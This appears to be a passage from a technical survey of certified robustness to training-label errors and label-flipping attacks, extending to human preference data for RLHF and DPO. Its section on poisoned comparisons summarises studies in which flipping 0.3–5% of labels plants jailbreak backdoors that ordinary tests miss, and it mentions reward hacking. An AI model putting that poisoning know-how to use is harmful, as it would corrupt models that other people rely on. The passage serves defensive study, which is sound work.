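Researchers measure certified accuracy against test labels, which also contain human mistakes. A wrong test label can make a correct prediction count as an error or an incorrect one count as correct, so measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by at most the share of wrong test labels. That share is about 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 3% for IMDB, which is too small to change most comparisons between certificates. Label mistakes matter more on RVL-CDIP, where the best published error rate, 1.2%, is about a ninth of the labels' error rate.

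Systematic labeling errors are more serious when the training and test sets share them, because a model that learns the errors scores well for repeating them. Northcutt and colleagues compared image classifiers on mislabeled ImageNet examples. NASNet, a large network, matched the original labels better than the much smaller ResNet-18 but matched the corrected labels less well. If annotators label receipts as spam in both the training and test sets, a spam filter's wrong predictions on receipts will count toward its certified accuracy, because the training labels strongly support them and the test labels match them.

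### Finding the labels worth checking

Exact counting can also help a defender decide which labels to check. For a weighted sum, the greedy order starts with the labels a prediction depends on most. If flipping the first few would change the prediction, someone can recheck those examples.

In the example from the discussion of exact radii, the five training labels have weights 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. All are 1, so the score is 1, and errors in the first two would change the prediction. If a careful annotator confirms that the first label is correct, changing the prediction takes errors in three of the others, so the radius rises from 1 to 2. If the annotator also confirms the second label, the remaining three have a total weight of 0.45. Even if all three are wrong, the score is still 0.55 and the prediction doesn't change.

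Errors in the unchecked labels can't change a prediction of class 1 once the contributions $g_i$ of the unchecked labels that support it add up to less than $s - \tfrac12$. The defender doesn't need to know how many of these labels are wrong, or whether their errors are independent. In the framework of Meyer and colleagues, checking a label removes it from the examples that may have errors. Their exact method took about 37 seconds for 1,000 income predictions, so a defender could screen a whole test set and start by checking the training labels that appear near the top of many lists.

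If a check reveals an error, the defender corrects the label and recalculates the score and the radius, because the centre of the certified region has moved. Sometimes one correction reverses the prediction, as it did for the hate-speech classifier that Yang and colleagues examined.

Checking labels in this order introduces a bias, though. The top of the list contains only labels that support the current prediction, so every correction weakens that prediction, and wrong labels that oppose it stay in the data. A defender who wants to retrain on the corrected labels should therefore check influential labels of both kinds.

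A second check of the labels can also be wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator checked labels on images whose true labels the researchers knew. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a model-assisted recheck of 100 annotations about research papers found that 26% were wrong, even though they had already passed human quality control. A second annotator would reduce an error rate of 29% to about 8% if the two erred independently, but they are likely to miss many of the same errors.

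People sometimes label more accurately with a model's help. Volkov and colleagues report that trained annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, at least in part, for about half of a set of difficult ImageNet images on which they and the language model had disagreed. For the other half, the annotators kept their own answers and were right, so the model could not have replaced them.

Reviewers cannot settle some predictions by checking labels, either because too many labels contribute or because they cannot agree on the right ones. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the model could abstain in such cases, or a person could decide. They also consider giving each applicant the most favourable outcome that any plausible training set would produce, but note that this is rarely possible when loans or jobs are limited.

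## Preference comparisons used to train language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from many such marks to give every answer a score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Both usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer a beats answer b with probability

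$$\sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where R is the score. A lead of one point means that people prefer a about 73% of the time.

Each comparison is a two-class training example. The input is the prompt with both answers, and the label records which answer was preferred. A label flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers without changing the text.

### How often people agree

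HH-RLHF is a widely used collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on 63% of comparisons. Wu asked 50 people to relabel HH-RLHF comparisons, and they matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76% agreement among annotators at OpenAI, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with one another. Agreement with OpenAI's researchers was another selection criterion, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

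Experts do not agree much more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts or daily life. In *TaP* (2025), agreement for human annotators was close to 80% on a sample of 300 comparisons.

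People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. Wu's study sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some explained in detail why they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Asking annotators for reasons is therefore a weak check on their labels.

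### From disagreement to flips

Suppose that every comparison has a better answer and that each annotator independently marks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a determines e:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The table applies this to 160,000 comparisons with one label each. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses a training set of that size.

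| Marks compared | Agreement | Implied error rate | Wrong marks in 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators in *TaP* | about 80% | 11% | 18,000 |
| OpenAI's annotators | 76% | 14% | 22,300 |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 27,700 |
| The same person, three days apart | 68% | 20% | 32,000 |
| Anthropic's researchers and annotators | 63% | 25% | 39,200 |

The last row assumes that researchers err as often as annotators. If the researchers were always right, 59,200 of the annotators' marks (37%) would be wrong. If errors are independent, taking the majority of three marks for each of the 5,651 research comparisons would reduce the expected number of wrong marks from about 980 to 450.

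The same agreement rates also fit a different account. If the experts always agreed on 43% of the research comparisons and chose at random on the rest, any two would still agree 71.4% of the time and all three about 57%. More than half of the comparisons would then have no better answer, so no label on them could be wrong. The truth is probably between these two accounts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators repeatedly encountered pairs too ambiguous or subjective to decide with confidence, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to differing values as well as to error.

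Even the lowest error rate in the table is far above what most image certificates cover. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing covered 0.35% of the labels for half the test images, and exact counting reached 2% for some predictions. Only MNIST 1/7 has certificates for more than 10%.

### Poisoned comparisons

Randomly swapping winners and losers lowers measured accuracy only slightly. When Wu swapped 10% of the winners in HH-RLHF, the accuracy of a reward model with 86 million parameters fell by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores shrank faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels for this model and at 33% for one with two billion parameters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found only a small loss on benchmarks after replacing 25% of the labels with random ones. Random replacement is milder than swapping the same share of labels, because a random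 label can be right by chance.

The harm from swapped labels depends heavily on which comparisons are swapped. With 30% swapped, Wu's reward models kept most of their signal if the swaps fell on the comparisons with the widest score gaps, and lost nearly all of it if they fell on the closest ones. In the early SVM experiments, by contrast, flips near the boundary did the least harm. Wu's result is also a concern for honest labelling, since people most often fail to repeat their slight preferences.

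Attackers with a narrow aim may need far fewer changes. *SAFER* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which poisoning 0.5% of comparisons was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. The attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) needed at least 5%. The paper suggests that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss such attacks, since the poisoned reward models in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) did about as well as clean ones on unpoisoned comparisons.

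In a set of 160,000 comparisons, an attack on 0.3% changes 480 of them, a share just within what randomized smoothing certified for half of CIFAR-10. An attack on 5% changes 8,000, a share beyond any certificate for that data set. Some of these attacks also rewrite the answers, which a label-flipping certificate does not cover.

### Certifying which answer scores higher

The least-squares method carries over to comparisons if the answers' features are frozen and label-free. Let $v_i$ be the features of the first answer in comparison i minus those of the second, and let $m_i$ be +1 if the first answer won and −1 if the second did. Ridge regression of the marks on the differences, with no constant term, gives weights w for a linear reward model. For two new answers whose features differ by v, the gap between their scores is

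$$v^\top w = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \alpha = V(V^\top V + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where the rows of V are the differences $v_i$. The first answer scores higher if the sum is positive. Flipping mark i changes $m_i$ to $-m_i$ and leaves every weight $\alpha_i$ alone.

Write $g_i = \alpha_i m_i$ for what each comparison contributes to a positive gap. If the defender flips every mark with probability q, the chance of a wrong vote is at most $e^{\psi(t)}$ for every positive t, with

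$$\psi(t) = \sum_i \log\big((1-q)e^{-t g_i} + q\,e^{t g_i}\big).$$

The smallest value of this bound gives the vote share p, and the two-class formula turns p into a radius.

Random flips multiply the average gap by 1 − 2q, so the gap keeps its sign when q is below one half, however strong the ridge penalty is. Comparisons therefore avoid the drift towards one class that probably lowered accuracy on the MNIST 1/7 image task. A constant classifier is also impossible, because exchanging the two answers reverses the prediction. The closest equivalent is a rule that ignores the labels, such as always preferring the longer answer, which no number of flips can change. Such a rule is plausible, since Wu found that scores depended more on length as the share of swapped labels grew.

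Suppose 160,000 comparisons have equal weight and 60% of them favour the first answer. The exact radius is 15,999 flips, because a 16,000th could produce a tie. The KL formula certifies about 800 flips at q = 0.4 and 3,500 at q = 0.01. Even the exact radius is below the 18,000 wrong labels expected at 80% agreement.

Human errors also shrink the radius. If the errors are independent, they multiply the average gap by 1 − 2e, which equals $\sqrt{2a-1}$, where e is the error rate and a is the rate at which two annotators agree. At 71.4% agreement this factor is 0.65, so with correct labels the 60–40 split would have been about 65–35 and the exact radius about 50% larger.

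As of October 2026, no published certificate appears to apply randomized label flips to preference training. Rose and Oprea's framework covers classifiers, so it could in principle certify a reward model's choice between two answers, but the defender would have to train at least a thousand reward models.

### Logistic losses and whole networks

Reward models and DPO normally use a logistic loss instead of squared error. If z is the predicted gap in favour of the first answer, the loss on a comparison with mark m is

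$$-\log\sigma(mz) = \log\big(2\cosh(z/2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}mz.$$

The mark appears only in the last term, so flipping it changes the slope of the loss by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. But the trained weights are no longer a weighted sum of the marks, so neither the Chernoff calculation nor greedy sorting applies.

Yang, Xu and Lai defend a simple form of DPO with fixed features, using the fact that flipping a comparison changes the slope of the training loss by a constant amount. Their defence removes the K comparisons whose flips could change the slope most, then bounds how far any K flips can move the trained parameters from those that clean data would have produced. When an attacker flipped exactly the 30% of comparisons with the largest effect, removing them reduced the trained model's divergence from the clean model to 0.018, compared with 0.155 without removal.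 Against a targeted attack, the defence improved on regularization alone by only 9%.

The bound could certify the ranking of two answers if the gap between their scores were large enough, but it is far too loose at this budget. With 48,000 flips and features that span all 384 dimensions, the formula for the unregularized defence gives a bound of at least 330 on how far the parameters can move. For a feature difference of length 1, a certified ranking would therefore need a lead of at least 330 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a lead of ten means near certainty.

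Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study a linear reward model trained on helpfulness ratings, using frozen features. Their attacker can watch the training and adapt, as a malicious user of a deployed chatbot might. The paper bounds the model's long-run average loss, which doesn't determine which of two particular answers the model scores higher.

The closest published certificate for language models trained with DPO comes from splitting the data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided HH-RLHF into 20 parts, trained a model on each, and had the models vote on every token (a word or piece of a word). With 20 models, the vote can be certified against at most nine changed comparisons, which would be 0.006% of 160,000. When a run-off between the two leading tokens was added, the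 first token of the answer was certified against nine changes for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, about the first eight tokens of an answer were certified against one changed comparison, and about one token against nine.

These certificates also cover rewritten answers. In tests with 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the ensemble cut the success rate of the most successful backdoor from 49% to 6%. However, some of the certified stability is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the models settling into stock replies or refusals. This often made later phrases more robust than early ones when the models voted on five-token phrases.

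### When a language model learns from the reward

A certificate for a linear reward model extends to one simple use of the model, best-of-N selection, in which a fixed language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The defender computes the exact radius for the comparison between the chosen answer and each of the other N − 1 answers. The smallest of these radii is the number of label flips against which the choice is certified.

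Reinforcement learning is harder. At each step the language model writes several answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, certify this choice of direction for each answer. With $h_j$ for the features of answer j, $\bar h$ for the group's average features and $A_j$ for the answer's lead over the average score, their radius is

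$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The radius measures how far the reward model's final weights can move before the direction reverses. Answers with a small radius get less influence, which improved results over other methods in most tests.

A ridge reward model would allow a radius counted in labels, unlike theirs. $A_j$ equals $w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, another weighted sum of the marks, so greedy sorting gives the number of flips needed to reverse the direction of the update. That count holds for one step and one group of answers. The size of each update also depends on the scores, so even a flip that doesn't reverse the direction changes the language model slightly. The model then writes different answers at the next step, and the defender has no certificate for those. Over many steps, the language model may also drift towards answers unlike any in the training comparisons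 and learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

### Losses built for random flips

Most work on noisy preferences assumes that the flips are random. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, supposes that each mark is wrong independently with a known probability ε below one half. If ℓ(m) is the ordinary loss for mark m, the method, called rDPO, trains on

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

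Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the loss on the correct label. For policies with fixed features, the gap between the trained model's expected reward and the best achievable has an upper bound proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label is flipped, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. At 63% agreement, where $\varepsilon$ is about 0.25, matching the bound for clean data takes nearly four times as many comparisons. In the paper's experiments, rDPO beat both DPO and cDPO, a heuristic that softens each label towards a tie. Practitioners also call this softening "label smoothing", but unlike randomized smoothing, it involves no vote and gives no certificate.

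The flip rate is rarely known, and later methods try to work without it. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to comparisons that are implausible under the model, and replaces the flip rate with a setting for how strongly to do this. *TPO* (2026) optimizes for the worst distribution of comparisons within a chosen distance of the observed one. Its tests, which include random flips and flips chosen by margin at rates from 10% to 40%, measure average accuracy. In these tests, the flip rate setting for the rDPO baseline was limited to at most 20%, and every method was tuned on clean data, which a defender with only poisoned comparisons would not have.

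Human errors do not fit the assumption of independent flips well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two data sets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Like a bound on average error, a bound on expected reward does not guarantee any particular ranking, even when the flips are random. With squared error, rDPO's correction is equivalent to dividing every label by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. If the ridge penalty stays the same, all the scores grow by the same factor and every pair of answers keeps its order. An attacker therefore needs exactly as many flips to reverse a ranking as without the correction. With the logistic loss, the correction can change rankings, but its guarantee still concerns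 the average over random flips.
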